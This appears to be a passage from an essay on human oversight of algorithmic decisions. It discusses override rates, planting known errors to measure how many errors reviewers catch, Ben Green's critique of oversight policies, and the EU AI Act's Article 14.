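The rate at which people override the system's advice seems to come closer to showing whether they are paying attention. Institutions can collect override rates without access to the model. *Toward AI epidemiology* proposes software that records overrides automatically while experts do their normal work, and compares this approach with research on smoking. Doctors established that smoking causes lung cancer, and governments acted on it, decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. Similarly, if loan officers override 30% of a system's recommendations about applicants with a past bankruptcy but only 2% of the rest, the bank knows where to investigate even if it can't explain how the model works.

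This is a good argument for comparing override rates between tasks, provided reviewers pay about the same attention to each. The proposal acknowledges that they often don't, because people look harder at high-stakes cases and so may override more of them even when the system's advice is no worse. It therefore recommends comparing cases with similar stakes.

The proposed software would also influence the override rate it records. A second AI model scores each recommendation against policy and evidence, and the expert sees the scores. If either score is medium or low, the software flags the recommendation and offers a way to override it. The expert may then override because of the score rather than her own judgement, and she is less likely to notice an error that the second model misses. The proposal would therefore use later outcomes, not overrides, as the main test of whether the scores are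 valid. So far the scoring has been tried on 19 published rheumatology cases, with no experts making live decisions.

### Telling a good system from an inattentive reviewer

The overall override rate is hardest to interpret when it is close to zero. If reviewers never reject correct recommendations, then

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers catch.

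A low rate can come from either factor. In the invented example below, two organisations each review 1,000 recommendations.

| | Good system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 180 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 5% |
| Overrides | 9 (0.9%) | 9 (0.9%) |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 171 |
| Catches among 100 planted errors | About 90 | About 5 |

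The first organisation needs to do nothing, but the second has to repair or withdraw the system and, in the meantime, give its reviewers more time, better training or fewer cases. A regulator that sees only the 0.9% figure can't tell which organisation it is looking at.

Planting known errors, as a laboratory could do in a coding agent's work, measures the catch rate directly and so separates it from the number of errors the system makes. Dividing the number of real overrides by the catch rate then gives an estimate of the number of real errors, which is 9/0.9 = 10 in the first organisation and 9/0.05 = 180 in the second. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags.

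Twenty planted errors are enough to measure reviewers' attention roughly, since careful reviewers would catch about 18 and inattentive ones about one. Estimating the system's quality takes many more. If reviewers catch 5 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the 9 overrides could mean there were between 80 and 550 real errors. At that point, it would be better to have an expert check a random sample of the system's recommendations.

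The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch every obvious planted error, such as a hiring system rejecting a surgeon for lacking a medical degree, may still miss most real errors of a subtler kind, such as slightly undervaluing foreign qualifications. The organisation has to use invented applicants or intercept the planted decisions, so that nobody loses a job because of the test. Reviewers should not be able to tell which cases are planted, or they may pay attention only to those.

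Setting a minimum override rate instead would be much simpler for a regulator, but reviewers could meet a 5% target by overriding one recommendation in 20 at random. If the system is good, nearly all of those overrides would replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that laws should rely on human oversight in this way. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, though the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that such policies can do harm. A faulty or controversial algorithm looks more acceptable if a person has the final say, so agencies adopt it with a false sense of security, and when it fails, they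 and the vendor can blame that person.

Studies of automation bias, such as the mammogram study in which radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions, support Green's claim about ability. They also suggest that Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of this bias is weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm without a human to approve its decisions.

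Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers often miss errors, that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, and that in some situations people may be unable to oversee a system at all. But they attribute many of these failures to poor design. They argue that an organisation should assign oversight explicitly, give overseers enough time and suitable tools, and divide the work between people who see different information. A recruiter who reads one application at a time can't see that a tool rejects women more often than men, but a colleague who looks at a month of decisions can. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, not by whether a person was present.

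They also distinguish tasks by difficulty. The easiest is taking over when a system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Detecting errors in individual outputs is harder, and the hardest task is for a person and a system together to do better than either would alone. Green's evidence counts most heavily against people's ability to do the harder tasks. Someone who can't spot a subtle error in a score may still be able to take over when the system stops working.

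Article 14 contains one institutional safeguard of this kind, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each person catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75%. But if both find the same lookalikes convincing, the second person catches almost none that the first missed. An organisation can measure how much their mistakes overlap by planting false matches.

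Adding layers of oversight doesn't guarantee that any of them work. New York City had a law, independent auditors and an enforcement department, yet the department found one problem where the comptroller found 17. The comptroller's review also supports the case for institutional design, because this additional layer of oversight found the weakness and led the department to promise changes. But the review came more than two years after the law took effect, too late for anyone an unfair tool had already rejected.

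Green himself favours institutional oversight, so his main disagreement with Gaube and colleagues is about who has to prove that it works. Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight is effective, before they adopt the algorithm. The public would then review and approve that justification. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting how oversight works, and leave much of the evidence to future research. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A company could measure this before using a system by testing its reviewers with planted errors under realistic time pressure. If reviewers still catch only 20% of the errors after better training and a lighter workload, their approval can't be treated as a safeguard, even if the company meets every other requirement on paper.
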